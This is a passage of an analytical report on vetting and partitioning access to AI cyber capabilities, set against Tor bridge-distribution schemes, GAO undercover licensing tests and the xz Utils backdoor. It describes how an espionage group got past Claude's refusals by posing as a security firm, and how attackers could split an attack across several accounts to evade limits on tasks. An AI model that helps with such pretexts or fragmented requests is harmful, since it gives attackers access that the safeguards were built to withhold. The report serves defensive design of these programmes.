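An impostor could be a patient, well-funded organisation, such as an intelligence service that sets up a security firm as a cover. The table gives rough estimates, by Dingledine's standard, of how much money and effort each of the main items would take an established firm and how much it would take the front. The estimates assume that reviewers check documents competently.

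| Evidence | Cost to an established firm | Could a well-funded front obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company registration and email domain | None | Yes, quickly |
| Photo ID and live selfie | A few minutes | Yes, if a real person fronts for it |
| Statements about its own security and background checks | Little, if the controls exist | Yes, because it vouches for itself |
| A year of registration | None | Yes, by waiting |
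| Certified testers | None | Yes, by employing them |
| A recent CVE credit | None | Yes, with skilled staff |
| Recent client reference or test report | Little | Only with real clients, if reviewers contact the client themselves |
| Testing accreditation | None | Possibly, but slowly and under an outside body's scrutiny |
| Authority to test critical infrastructure | Little | Very unlikely, if the operator and the government confirm it |

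A front organisation can supply most of the items that depend only on the applicant. It has more difficulty with items that depend on an outsider with something to lose, such as an accreditation body or a client. Anthropic seems to recognise this. It tells applicants to link to sources it can check independently, such as public registries, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

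The rule for established firms has a weakness, because any one item from the list is enough and some items are much stronger evidence than others. An accreditation requires an outside body to examine the firm itself. A CVE credit shows that somebody found a flaw, which a skilled attacker could also do. AI models are also making flaws much easier to find, so a credit will become weaker evidence about the firm that holds it. A small firm that meets all four requirements of its own route has arguably proved more than a larger one with a single credit.

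The statements about security make it harder for an outsider to steal an honest customer's access, but they can't show that an applicant is lying.

A determined adversary could go further and run a genuine business with real clients and test reports, so that all its documents would be true. Its ownership and sources of funding would expose it. Neither is on the programme's published list, though Anthropic may look into them during verification. Applications for the Red Team tier already take two weeks or more, so questions about ownership would add little delay.

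Attackers already pose as security testers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The group got around the model's refusals partly by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm running defensive tests.

The group told this story to the model, not to a reviewer, and needed no documents, so the case doesn't show that such a group would pass the checks for Red Team Access. It does show that a state-backed attacker thought of the disguise without any vetting programme to prompt it, and such attackers can afford to set up a company if a programme requires one. The case is also a strong argument for verifying who the user is outside the conversation, because anyone can claim to be a tester within it.

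### The criteria for biology

Carter and Butchello set out a comparable list for biological tools. They based it on the way companies that make synthetic DNA screen their customers. The checks accumulate over the four levels of risk:

| Tool's risk level | Checks before a user may download the tool |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Working email address or phone number; affiliation with an institution or group that has a legitimate interest |
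| 3 | Also a phone or video call, or government ID; evidence of being part of the scientific community, such as publications; safety training where it exists |
| 4 | Also documents for a specific project, such as a grant; evidence of institutional support; contact with a colleague who knows the plans |

For users who reach the tool through an API, the requirements drop by one level.

Anthropic's programme asks an individual for photo ID at its lowest tier, while Carter and Butchello introduce it at level 3, and only as one option. At the top of their scale, however, they give more weight than Anthropic does to a particular piece of work. A tester's authorisation changes from client to client, so Anthropic mostly approves a team and relies on it to have permission for each test. A biologist's project usually has a funder, a host institution and colleagues whom a reviewer can ask about it.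 To fake a project, a front company would also have to invent or deceive those people.

Their checks on users include nothing like Anthropic's rules on authentication and devices, which seems a real omission for the higher levels. A legitimate university laboratory may still have poor computer security, and someone who steals its login would get the access it was approved for.

DNA suppliers ask for more than this framework does when a customer orders a sequence that resembles part of a pathogen or toxin. They often want documents proving that the institution is legitimate and a signature from its biosafety officer, who oversees laboratory safety. Carter and Butchello ask for less because an AI tool supplies only information. Still, a biosafety officer's signature looks worth requiring for a level 4 tool. Serious laboratories already have such an officer, so the signature is easy for them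 to get, and a reviewer can reach the officer through the institution's switchboard instead of using contact details from the application.

Requirements like these also exclude people who should get in. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. By Dingledine's standard, the problem is that a famous university can easily produce a grant letter and a list of publications, but a new institute in a poor country may find them as hard to obtain as an impostor would. The framework lets reviewers accept a "reasonable explanation" when the usual evidence is missing, and one person interviewed for it wanted a human to make such decisions instead of an automated check.

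Flexible screening helps honest outsiders, but a reasonable explanation is also the easiest thing for an impostor to supply. Reviewers would be safer accepting unusual evidence than accepting less evidence. They could call a known scientist in the same country who has worked with the applicant. This is close to entry by invitation, in which existing users vouch for new ones.

Screening applicants takes time, and many developers of biological tools are small academic groups with high staff turnover. Carter and Butchello therefore recommend shared platforms that would handle access for many tools. A shared platform could also detect when an applicant refused by one developer applied to another.

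### Undercover tests

To find out whether reviewers check what the requirements say they should, somebody has to apply under false pretences. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has done this several times with licences for radioactive materials. Hospitals and industry need these materials, but terrorists could use a "dirty bomb" to spread them over an area.

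GAO's *Nuclear Security* describes how, in 2007, investigators obtained a genuine licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a company that existed only on paper. They hardly had to leave their Washington office except to collect and send post in another state. They then altered the licence to remove its quantity limit and, according to GAO, reached agreements to buy devices that together contained a dangerous amount of radioactive material.

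After the NRC tightened its procedures, GAO tried again and published the results in 2016. It applied three times, to the NRC and to states that issue licences on the NRC's behalf, and obtained one licence. White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, stressed that GAO had succeeded "in only one case". GAO altered this licence too, and the orders it placed with two companies could have given it twice the authorised quantity.

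In the review that failed, GAO had made no attempt to make its site look like a working business, Exchange Monitor reported. A state official accepted assurances that the company would build its facilities, hire qualified staff and construct secure storage once it had the licence. An impostor can make such promises as easily as a genuine applicant. Anthropic's request for a test report or client reference from the past year is better in this respect because a reviewer can verify the work, but an applicant's description of how they intend to use Claude is a promise like GAO's.

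In a later test, reported in 2022, GAO's investigators bypassed the licensing officials and used shell companies with fraudulent licences to buy material from two vendors. Even good vetting achieves little if the seller doesn't confirm the licence with whoever issued it. In response, NRC staff reminded licence holders to verify a buyer's licence before transferring material, and the commission began work on stricter rules. AI companies that sell through cloud providers could have the same problem. Anthropic largely avoids it by having customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft link their cloud accounts to its own verification portal, so it makes the decision and keeps the record itself.

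DNA suppliers did worse in 2024, when a team led by Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers and 36 shipped them. This tested both the software that recognises dangerous sequences and the checks on customers. Because the team had disguised the sequences, many suppliers may not have realised that they should look more closely at the customer. An AI programme can fail in the same way if reviewers examine an applicant closely only after a filter has flagged something.

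### Reading the results of a test

GAO's 2016 test succeeded in one of three attempts, which is too few to estimate the admission rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from just under 1% to about 91%. The result therefore doesn't show whether the rate was low, as White implied with "only one case", or high. The one success does prove that the weakness existed, and it was enough to show the NRC where it was.

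A clean result is easier to misread. Suppose an AI company commissions 60 false applications and its reviewers reject every one. The true admission rate might be zero, but it might also be a few per cent, with the company having been lucky. To see how high it could be, let p be the chance that a false applicant gets in. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

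(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 60 attempts it gives 5%, and the exact answer is 4.9%. The company could therefore claim with 95% confidence only that it admits fewer than about one false applicant in 20. To claim 1%, it would need 300 attempts with no false applicant admitted, and to claim 0.1%, it would need 3,000.

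A 5% admission rate for impostors is too high for a large programme. If impostors again make up 1% of applicants and 5% of them get in, about 0.05% of approved users will be impostors. Among 1,000 approved users, the chance of at least one impostor is then about 40%. Sixty rejections in a row would be consistent with that 5% admission rate.

The rule also assumes that the test applicants resemble the real ones. If all 60 applications rely on the same forged certificate, and reviewers learn to spot it after the first, the company has run closer to one test than 60. And if the testers spend an afternoon on each application, the limit applies only to impostors who put in similar effort. GAO's unfurnished site was a deliberately weak disguise, which made its success more damning. If every regulator had turned it away, the result would have shown very little about how they would handle an intelligence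 service with a year to prepare.

Few companies will run 3,000 convincing false applications, so undercover tests are much better at finding faults than at proving that none remain. A company would do better to run a few dozen for each tier, varying the cover stories and not telling reviewers when the tests will happen. Whenever a false applicant gets through, it should record which piece of evidence persuaded the reviewers. It should also let some testers reapply after seven days, as a real impostor would.

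## Limiting what each user can reach

Even careful reviewers will approve some impostors, so a programme also has to limit what each impostor can get. Bridge distributors do this by partitioning, or giving each user only a small share of the bridges. AI companies will find this hard to copy because all their users share the same model.

### Pools, groups and buckets

The first step is to create separate pools, as Tor's designers proposed, one for each channel through which people make requests. When China broke Tor's web channel, the bridges in the Gmail pool presumably kept working for another six months.

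The distributor then limits how many bridges each user gets. Tor's limit was three per request, according to *Enemy At the Gateways* (Nasr, Farhang and colleagues, 2017). A user with three bridges has spares if one is blocked, but if the supply stays the same, three times as many people share each bridge. Extra bridges therefore help only while impostors are fairly rare. Wang and colleagues started their rBridge simulation with 1,000 users, 200 bridges and three bridges per user, so 15 people shared each bridge. If 5% of the users are impostors who get every bridge they know blocked, an honest user has about a 15% chance of losing all three. With one bridge per user, only five people would share each bridge, and the chance of losing it would be 23%. If 10% are impostors, an honest user with three bridges has a 50% chance of being cut off, compared with 41% for a user with one.

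The distributor also stops giving out a bridge once that bridge has a set number of users, which is ten in Salmon and 40 in rBridge.

Lox enforces these limits with what Tulloch and Goldberg call buckets of bridges. A stranger who joins with an open invitation gets a bucket of one bridge, while someone invited by a trusted user gets a bucket of three. The server publishes the full list of buckets in encrypted form and gives each user the key to one. A censor who downloads the whole list can read only the buckets its agents have keys to.

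The server groups the one-bridge buckets in threes. It assigns people who join on about the same day to one of the three bridges. Those whose bridge stays unblocked for 30 days can move to a larger bucket that contains all three, so an impostor who waits that long can get three bridges blocked instead of one.

Everyone in a Lox bucket knows the same three bridges, so one impostor can leave them all without a working bridge, but the damage stays within that bucket. In rBridge, the server picks each user's three bridges at random. An impostor there affects more people, but most of them keep at least one bridge unless other impostors know the rest.

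### Choosing the size of a group

Wang and colleagues give a formula for λ, the chance that the censor blocks a particular bridge:

λ = 1 − (1 − fp)^g.

Here f is the fraction of users who are impostors, p is the probability that an impostor who knows a bridge gets it blocked, and g is the number of users who share the bridge.

The calculation is the same as for the chance of at least one disaster in a vetted-access programme, except that partitioning replaces the whole membership N with the small group g. The impostors are still there, but each honest user is exposed only to the few people who share their bridge.

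When f is 5% and p is 1, λ is about 40% for groups of ten and 87% for groups of 40. The table applies the formula to 1,000 users with three bridges each.

| Users per bridge | Bridges needed | Chance of a block | Bridges left working | Honest users left with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 23% | 464 | 1% |
| 10 | 300 | 40% | 180 | 6% |
| 20 | 150 | 64% | 54 | 26% |
| 40 | 75 | 87% | 10 | 66% |

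Groups of ten need four times as many bridges as groups of 40. The censor blocks more bridges in total with the smaller groups, 120 against 65, because there are more to find, but far more also stay unblocked.

Small groups also make the culprits easier to identify. With p at 1, an impostor always loses all three bridges. An honest user has only a 6% chance of losing all three in groups of ten, but a 66% chance in groups of 40, where such a record is very weak evidence of guilt. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern but chose a cap of 40 to avoid leaving the bridges underused. Large groups were workable partly because rBridge requires users to spend credits on replacement bridges, and blockers soon run out of credits. In their simulation with 5% impostors, about half the bridges were never blocked.

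The formula can also understate the risk, because it counts only the bridges a censor has blocked, not all the bridges it knows. Suppose impostors get only a fifth of their bridges blocked. In groups of 40, λ falls to 33%, but the censor still knows 87% of the bridges and can block the rest of those whenever it likes. Wang and colleagues simulated a censor that waited until day 300 and then blocked everything at once. The number of working bridges fell from 500 to 150, and a quarter of users had no working bridge. Holding back 50 bridges that no user had ever seen halved that share.

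Lox faces a similar risk when it merges buckets. The 30-day wait filters out only impostors who act early. If ten newcomers shared each of the three bridges, 30 people will share the merged bucket. If 5% of newcomers are impostors who wait out the 30 days, there is a 79% chance that the merged bucket contains at least one.

### How many bridges are enough

Mahdian's *Fighting Censorship with Algorithms* (2010) addresses how many bridges a distributor needs to guarantee every honest user a working one, if it knows the number of impostors, t, among its users. According to Lantern's summary, the distributor divides the users into t groups and gives each group one bridge. When the censor blocks a bridge, the distributor splits that group in half and gives each half a new bridge. The groups with impostors keep shrinking until each impostor is alone.

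An impostor can spoil at most one bridge at each size of group, so the censor can block no more than

t × (1 + ⌈log₂(N/t)⌉)

bridges, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 10 impostors among 10,000 users, the limit is 110. Zamani, Saia and Crandall (2016), in *TorBricks*, give this expression as the total number of bridges the method requires. If the distributor follows the halving rule literally, however, it also needs a bridge for every half that turns out to be clean, which brings the total to as many as 210. That is still remarkably few for 10,000 people.

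No method could do enormously better. Lantern summarises Mahdian's argument that the pattern of blocks must carry enough information to identify the impostors among the users. Identifying 10 impostors among 10,000 users takes about 111 bits, and each block supplies only a few.

The arithmetic makes the scheme look much more practical than it is. The distributor must know t in advance and, as Wang and colleagues point out, needs bridges that can carry any number of users. In the example, 1,000 people share each of the first bridges. An honest user who is unlucky in every split would lose ten bridges in a row before escaping the impostor.

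TorBricks, a system by Zamani and colleagues, removes the need to know t. It starts with 32 bridges and assigns one at random to each user. If the censor blocks at least 60% of them, TorBricks starts a new round with twice as many, so it adds bridges only in response to blocking. In a round where the censor stays below the threshold, an honest user could still have up to a 60% chance of getting a bad bridge. TorBricks therefore runs 3 × log₂ N copies of the scheme in parallel and gives each user a bridge from every copy, which makes it very unlikely that all of a user's bridges are bad.

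Zamani and colleagues prove that every honest user will almost certainly get a working bridge, in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of t, the number of impostors. For N users, the system uses at most (10t + 96) × log₂ N bridges. With 10 impostors among 10,000 users, that limit is about 2,600 bridges, and each user gets 40. Tor had about 3,000 bridges running in March 2016, so ten impostors could cause the system to use most of them.

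If an attack is so large that a round would need too many bridges, TorBricks stops sharing bridges among users and assigns each user a separate one. With 10,000 users, about 100 impostors would be enough to force this. The proof also assumes that the distributor always knows when the censor has blocked a bridge and can always find more. Zamani and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs many bridges when there are many impostors, and ask whether the guarantee is stronger than practice requires. A distributor willing to leave a few users without access might need far fewer bridges.

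### Assigning bridges by stable matching

Both methods treat users as interchangeable until a block occurs. Nasr and colleagues instead use what the distributor already knows about users to decide who shares a proxy. They borrow an algorithm that Gale and Shapley devised in 1962 for assigning students to colleges.

In the original, every student applies to their favourite college. A college with q places provisionally keeps the q applicants it likes best and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. The college then compares the new applicants with those it was keeping, and again keeps the q it likes best. When every student either has a provisional place or has no colleges left to apply to, the provisional places become final. The result is stable, meaning that no student and college would both prefer each other to what they have.

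The proxy distributor scores both users and proxies. A user's score rises with the time they have spent using earlier proxies, up to a limit, and falls with the number of requests they make and the number of blocked proxies they know. A proxy's score depends on how many people use it and for how long. The scores also account for distance, so people in the same area tend to get the same proxies. The distributor gives the best proxies to the users with the best records, and suspicious users end up sharing proxies with each other.

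Grouping suspected impostors together can save a lot of bridges. If a distributor randomly assigns 1,000 users to 100 bridges, ten to a bridge, and 50 of the users are impostors, it will lose about 40 bridges. If it could put all the impostors together, it would lose five. No scoring system will sort people that well, but even partial sorting helps.

Nasr and colleagues simulated each setting over five years. When they added no new proxies, even a simple censor that blocked every proxy as soon as it found it gradually won. Each setting had a break-even rate for adding proxies. The system decayed below that rate, and proxies went unused above it. A censor that coordinated its agents did more damage than the independent agents in earlier studies, and spreading the agents over many locations did more damage than running them all from a single network. Against the simple censor, the matching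 method kept more users connected than rBridge did.

If many impostors joined in the first year, the system often failed to recover even with plenty of new proxies, because honest users who had shared proxies with impostors had acquired bad records. The system did much better with 2% impostors in the first year and 10% afterwards than with 10% from the beginning.

All of this depends on scores whose weights Nasr and colleagues chose themselves, because nobody has good data on how censors' agents behave. *The Game Has Changed* (Fares, Fulsundar and Hopper, 2026) revisits the model with short-lived proxies and censors that analyse traffic.

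### What an AI company can divide

An AI company can't split up its model among users, but it can limit what each user does with it. It can set which tasks they may give the model, which systems they may target, how much and how long they may use it, how many colleagues may join them, and whether they may pass the results to customers.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program uses several of these limits. All three tiers include the same Claude models but differ in how much the safeguards allow.

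| Tier | Work it permits | Approved users |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, writing rules to detect attacks, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, imitating known attackers, developing exploits and offensive tools | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 |

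The programme loosens only the cyber safeguards. The biology safeguards stay in place at every tier, so an impostor who gets in as a penetration tester gets no extra help with making a pathogen. This separation is the programme's closest equivalent to Tor's pools, and it hardly hinders honest security workers.

The boundaries within cyber are less clear. Dividing access by type of task makes sense because a classifier can recognise a request for an exploit more easily than it can recognise bad intentions. But Defense Access includes checking whether a vulnerability is real, and the most convincing way to do that is often to exploit it. Refusing these requests would stop defenders from finishing their work, but allowing them would give lower-tier users part of the higher tier's access. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still get refusals for permitted work while it adjusts the safeguards.

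Limits on targets depend mostly on users being honest. By default, an approved organisation may work only on its own code, products and infrastructure, apart from independent research to find and report flaws in other people's software. The model can't determine who owns a network from its address, and an impostor can lie about it. OpenAI trained GPT‑6 Cyber to stay within the scope a researcher sets, which should prevent accidents but does less against an impostor, because the impostor sets the scope too.

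An AI company could enforce this limit more firmly by asking a system's owner to confirm a list of permitted addresses and blocking connections to any others. That would work where the model reaches the target through tools the company controls, but not where users run the tools on their own computers, as many professional testers do, or paste code into a conversation.

### Volume, time and seats

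Capping how much each user can use the model does little to prevent a single break-in. The attacks in AISI's tests cost so little to run that a cap low enough to stop one would make the model useless for honest testers. A cap could still stop an impostor from attacking hundreds of organisations at once. Anthropic publishes no such cap for the programme. On some individual plans, subscribers can use only half of their weekly allowance on its Mythos and Fable models, but they can buy more, so the limit serves a commercial purpose rather than a protective one.

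Time limits would suit penetration testing. A test usually has a client, a start date and an end date, so the permission could expire with the contract. Someone who stole a tester's account between contracts would then get only the ordinary model. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time, but it announces no fixed term for an approval. Bridge distributors can't end a user's access this way, because they can't take back an address.

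The caps of 75 and 25 users are the closest parallel to the cap on users per bridge. Suppose each user at an honest firm has a 0.1% chance of misusing the access or having their account stolen. The chance that this happens with at least one user is about 7% for 75 users and about 2.5% for 25.

Anthropic backs the caps with rules about who can use a seat. Only members of the team named in the application may join, and every administrator of the organisation's developer account counts towards the total. Administrators have to turn on the special access for particular workspaces, which are separate areas within the account with their own members, and they can't choose the default one. If the organisation goes over its limit on the developer account, all its workspaces lose the access until it is back under. On the enterprise version of Claude, administrators assign the access to particular roles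 instead. An engineer elsewhere in the company therefore doesn't get a model with looser safeguards just because the security team has one. The smaller Team plan can't separate people in this way, and Anthropic offers it only Defense Access.

These rules protect honest firms from careless or dishonest employees and from account thieves. They are much less effective against a front company, whose employees are all impostors. Such a company may need only one seat, since one person can run many copies of a model at once. A seat cap also doesn't limit how many people an impostor can hurt, while a cap on group size does for bridges.

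### Rules on serving clients

A security firm does most of its work for other people, so it could offer a way around the screening. If its customers could use the model freely through its product, they would all have access without applying.

Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product that an approved organisation offers to clients. In a managed service, only the firm's own staff give Claude instructions and see its raw output, which they review before giving customers the finished work. A firm can also apply to offer a product for defensive work in which customers can't direct the model, as long as the firm keeps data retention on. Products that let customers write their own prompts aren't yet eligible. A firm that serves customers without approval breaks the terms and may lose its access.

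These restrictions are stronger than the seat caps because they put a person with something to lose between the model and the stranger. They still depend on the firm checking its clients. A penetration test report describes how to break into a system, so a client who doesn't own that system would find a well-written report at least as useful as the model's raw output. The firm should confirm the test with the system's owner before starting.

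### Recombining the pieces

Limits on tasks have a weakness that limits on bridges don't. An attacker could collect harmless-looking pieces through several accounts and combine them elsewhere. On one account, the attacker might pose as a software maintainer and ask for flaws in a widely used program. On another, they might pose as a member of a hospital's security team and ask which attacks the hospital's monitoring would miss. On a third, they might ask for help checking whether a flaw is real. None of these requests is for an attack, and each could pass as defensive work.

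A censor that pools the addresses its agents have collected can block only those bridges, so ten agents do at most ten times the damage of one. With AI access, however, pieces of an attack that are worthless on their own can be dangerous when combined, so adding up what each account may do underestimates what the accounts can do together.

The attacker may not need several accounts, either. All three requests could come from one Defense account over a few weeks, and spreading them out mainly makes the pattern harder to notice. An impostor with Red Team Access has even less need to recombine anything, because that tier already permits exploits and offensive tools.

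One reply is that the company only has to withhold a step the attacker needs, such as turning a flaw into a working exploit. The attacker then can't get that step from Defense accounts, however many they control. The reply holds for attackers with little skill, but a capable group can do the step itself or get it from an open model, since the best of those are only months behind. The company would have to keep checking that the step is still hard to get elsewhere.

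Splitting the work across accounts also makes the attack harder. The Astra models beat AISI's network by working on it for hours and building on earlier results. An attacker who shows each account only a fragment loses that advantage and has to do the planning personally or with a weaker model. This probably stops some amateurs and slows down everyone else. How much ability the attacker loses is unknown, and AISI's tests don't measure it because they gave one model the whole task.

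Screening applicants gives less protection here than it seems to. If an attack needed three approved identities and each false application had a 10% chance of success, all three would succeed on the first attempt only one time in a thousand. But the attacker can reapply, buy access from approved users, or make every request through one account. The company therefore has to examine each account's whole history as well as single requests, and compare accounts that share a target or a means of payment.

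Attackers can get around limits on tasks by combining work from several accounts, but this works less well against limits on targets, because most pieces of an attack on a hospital's network involve that network. If the company requires the hospital's confirmation before anyone can direct its model at the hospital's live systems, extra accounts don't help an attacker reach them. Partitioning does little to stop an attacker from finding flaws in the hospital's open-source software, because thousands of other organisations use the same software and anyone may legitimately examine it. The hospital then depends on a maintainer finding the flaw first and on its own staff installing the fix.

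## Raising access as a user builds a record

A limit strict enough for a stranger is too strict for somebody who has used a system honestly for a year. Reputation systems therefore give new users little access and expand it as their record grows. In bridge distribution, that record consists mainly of how long the user's bridges have kept working. rBridge, Salmon and Lox all use this measure, but they turn it into access differently.

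### Credits in rBridge

An rBridge user has three bridges and earns credits from each one. The user earns nothing from a bridge for the first 75 days, then one credit a day until day 375, for a total of 300 credits. If the censor blocks the bridge, everyone who knew it stops earning credits from it, and a replacement costs 45 credits. Users can buy a bridge only to replace a blocked one, so nobody has more than three working bridges at a time.

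Wang and colleagues derived the 75 and 375 days from the supply of new bridges. With 1,000 users, three bridges per user and 40 users per bridge, 75 bridges are in use. If volunteers supply one new bridge a day, replacing all 75 takes 75 days, so a bridge has to last at least that long on average. If volunteers supply only one every five days, a bridge has to last 375 days. Tor had recruited about 400 bridges in the year to May 2012, so one a day was realistic.

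The price of a new bridge was set so that credits from surviving bridges would roughly pay to replace the lost ones. If 5% of users were impostors who blocked every bridge they were given, the expected loss was about 87 bridges in every 100. The 13 survivors would earn up to 3,900 credits, or about 45 for each lost bridge.

An impostor who gets all three bridges blocked on the first day never earns a credit or receives a fourth bridge. A user needs more than 236 credits to be eligible to invite others, which takes about 154 days if all three bridges survive.

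### Levels in Salmon and Lox

Salmon users start at level 0 and can rise to level 6. The first step up takes two days without a block, and each later step takes twice as long as the one before, so reaching level 6 takes 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 days. Douglas and colleagues chose doubling so that honest newcomers could leave the bottom levels quickly while the top level stayed slow to reach. A user drops one level each time the censor blocks a server they know, and the block also counts towards a ban.

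Salmon normally gives users servers of their own level, and a server's level is that of its least trusted user. An impostor who strikes in the first week therefore mostly harms other newcomers. Users at higher levels also get faster servers.

Lox has five levels:

| Level | What the user gets | Earliest day | Wait for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One bridge | 0 | 30 days |
| 1 | Three bridges | 30 | 14 days |
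| 2 | Two invitations | 44 | 28 days |
| 3 | Four invitations, and new bridges after a block | 72 | 56 days |
| 4 | Six invitations, then eight after a further 84 days | 128 | None |

Demoting a newcomer would achieve nothing, because anyone can throw away their credential and rejoin Lox as a stranger. Lox instead denies replacement bridges to users below level 3, who have to start again if the censor blocks the ones they have. Users at level 3 or 4 can move to a new bucket of bridges, but they drop two levels. Lox counts these moves. After three, a user can't rise above level 3. After four, the limit is level 2, so the user can no longer get replacements.

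Tulloch and Goldberg call their thresholds "demonstrative, not prescriptive" and did not fully evaluate how well the levels resist fake accounts. The table is an example, and their paper alone doesn't justify using its numbers in another programme.

### What the simulations found

Wang and colleagues tested rBridge on 1,000 initial users with 200 bridges, adding one bridge a day and inviting new users each week as capacity allowed. When 5% of potential users worked for the censor and blocked each bridge as soon as they received it, over 95% of users always had a working bridge. About 2% lost all three of their bridges before they had earned enough credits to replace any, and under the rules they could not regain access. The user base hardly grew for the first 150 to 200 days because nobody had enough credits to invite anyone.

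rBridge coped easily with 10% impostors, and Wang and colleagues judged its performance at 30% "still acceptable". At 50% it failed. They had tuned the rules for 5%, so the results at 10% and 30% are the better test. All the results assume that the distributor always knows which bridges the censor has blocked, and that the censor learns about bridges only through its agents.

The rBridge paper also compares rBridge with Proximax, which keeps a record for each channel through which bridges spread, so one impostor spoils the record of everyone in the channel. To keep 200 users connected for 30 days, Proximax needed at least 2,400 bridges, while rBridge, which keeps a record for each person, needed 108.

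rBridge did much worse than Salmon in the comparison by Douglas and colleagues, losing over three times as many users (69% against 22%). Some of their conditions favoured rBridge, since they gave its honest users unlimited credits. But they also cut its groups from 40 users to ten while still giving each user three bridges. The 69% comes from a run with 1,000 servers for 10,000 users. At ten places per server, that makes 10,000 places, enough to give three each to only a third of the users. Depending on how the simulation allotted the places, many rBridge users may have had no bridge before the censor did anything, and the description of the comparison doesn't settle the point.

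The case for trust levels themselves is stronger. Douglas and colleagues also ran Salmon without its levels, and the censor could then cut off significantly more people.

### The patient impostor

These results mostly concern impostors who act quickly. An agent who leaves three rBridge bridges alone for 225 days earns 150 credits from each, or 450 in total. That is well above the 236 needed to invite others, and the agent can use any invitation to bring in another agent.

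Wang and colleagues simulated agents who waited 120 or 225 days before blocking each bridge. Bridges served people for longer than when agents blocked them immediately, and the user base grew faster. But when the agents waited 225 days, about 10% of users had no bridge for 15% of the time, a greater loss of access than immediate blocking caused.

The rules also allow a quicker attack. After 225 days, an agent could get all three bridges blocked, then keep buying replacements and getting those blocked until the credits ran out. Each replacement takes 45 credits, so an agent with 450 credits could buy about ten and expose around 13 bridges instead of three. Limiting how fast users may spend credits would slow this attack, but it would also delay honest users who had just lost their bridges.

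In the coordinated attack on day 300, when the number of working bridges fell from 500 to 150, a reserve of 100 unused bridges prevented most of the harm to users, but not all of it, because about 10% of users had joined shortly before the attack and didn't yet have the credits for a replacement.

Douglas and colleagues admit that Salmon doesn't fully solve this problem either. A government might be satisfied with a day or two of disruption during protests, and would have good reason to keep its agents quiet until then. The researchers suspected that China was already doing something similar with VPN Gate, a public system that mixes real server addresses with decoys. Their own script, running for nine days on one free cloud machine, confirmed 3,101 working servers. A censor could have done the same and blocked nearly the whole system, yet VPN Gate was still serving users in China in 2016.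 China may have been saving the block for an emergency, though this is a guess about its motives.

In Lox, such an attack takes at least 72 days to prepare. Tulloch and Goldberg describe a censor who blocks the trusted bridges around an election, lets users move to their replacements, and then blocks those as well. The censor may not need a second agent to find the replacements, because Lox moves all eligible users of a blocked bucket, including the impostor, to the same new one, which keeps friends on the same bridges. After the first move, the honest users are two levels lower, so they have to wait another 28 or 42 days before they can move again.

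### Two years of useful work on xz Utils

The bridge simulations can't show how long a real adversary would wait, but the attack on xz Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems use, provides one example. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) records that a contributor called "Jia Tan" sent the project a harmless first patch on 29 October 2021 and went on to send useful ones. By 30 December 2022, 14 months after the first patch, Jia Tan could change the project's code directly. In March 2023, Jia Tan began publishing its releases.

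On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on some Linux systems without logging in. A developer, Andres Freund, found it about a month later, when it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora.

The attacker waited 847 days between the first patch and the backdoor. That is more than twice as long as a bridge can earn credits in rBridge, and over six times as long as it takes to reach the top trust level in Salmon or Lox. Someone this patient would have got through all three systems, but a programme that made honest researchers wait two years would be of little use to them.

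Other accounts helped speed up the promotion. In 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed its maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand over control. Collin had told them that the project was an unpaid hobby and he had long-term mental health problems. Cox thinks the accounts were probably fakes created to pressure Collin. One advantage of a fixed waiting time is that no number of Sybil accounts can shorten it by complaining to a tired reviewer.

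xz Utils is a single case, and one in which the attacker was caught, so it can't show how common such patience is. It does show that an adversary can build an excellent record by doing excellent work. Anthropic's lowest cyber tier is open to open-source maintainers. In 2023, a reviewer who looked up Jia Tan would have found a real maintainer of widely used software, with over a year of public contributions. The programme's identity check would have required a real person with a real document, which a government could supply.

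### What a false researcher pays to wait

Suppose an impostor gives up something worth c for each day of good behaviour, has to wait T days for a higher level, and would gain G from reaching it. Waiting is worthwhile if

G > c × T.

For a censor, c is substantial because its citizens keep reading blocked sites while its agents wait. An agent who leaves three rBridge bridges working for 225 days may be sharing each of them with 39 other people. A long wait therefore benefits honest users even when it fails to expose an agent.

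For a false researcher, who can use the model throughout, c may be close to zero. A front company can sell honest security tests while it waits. If those tests make a profit, c is negative, and no value of T will deter the company. The tests do help its clients, as Jia Tan's early patches helped users, but that help doesn't weaken the planned attack.

Delay can still reduce G, because defenders fix flaws in the meantime and open models catch up. An impostor who has to wait six months for a capability might by then be able to download an open model that comes close to it. But if the programme makes people wait only once, an impostor who has waited gets every new model on release.

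A better arrangement would make the delay depend on the model as well as the person. The access table in OpenAI's guide to Daybreak has something like this effect. With Blue access, the older GPT-5.6 Sol refuses less, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red access. GPT-6 Astra also keeps its standard safeguards unless the Blue user belongs to a workspace approved for Red. This matters because both Astra models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. OpenAI doesn't present this as a waiting period, and it may be sorting the models by capability alone. It could still create a waiting period by loosening each model's safeguards for Blue users once open models had become as capable.

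Delay reduces the impostor's gain less in biology than in software. A software maker can fix a flaw in a week, but a dangerous pathogen design may still work years later. Someone prepared to spend months in a laboratory is also unlikely to give up because they must wait a few more months for access.

### How AI programmes use a track record

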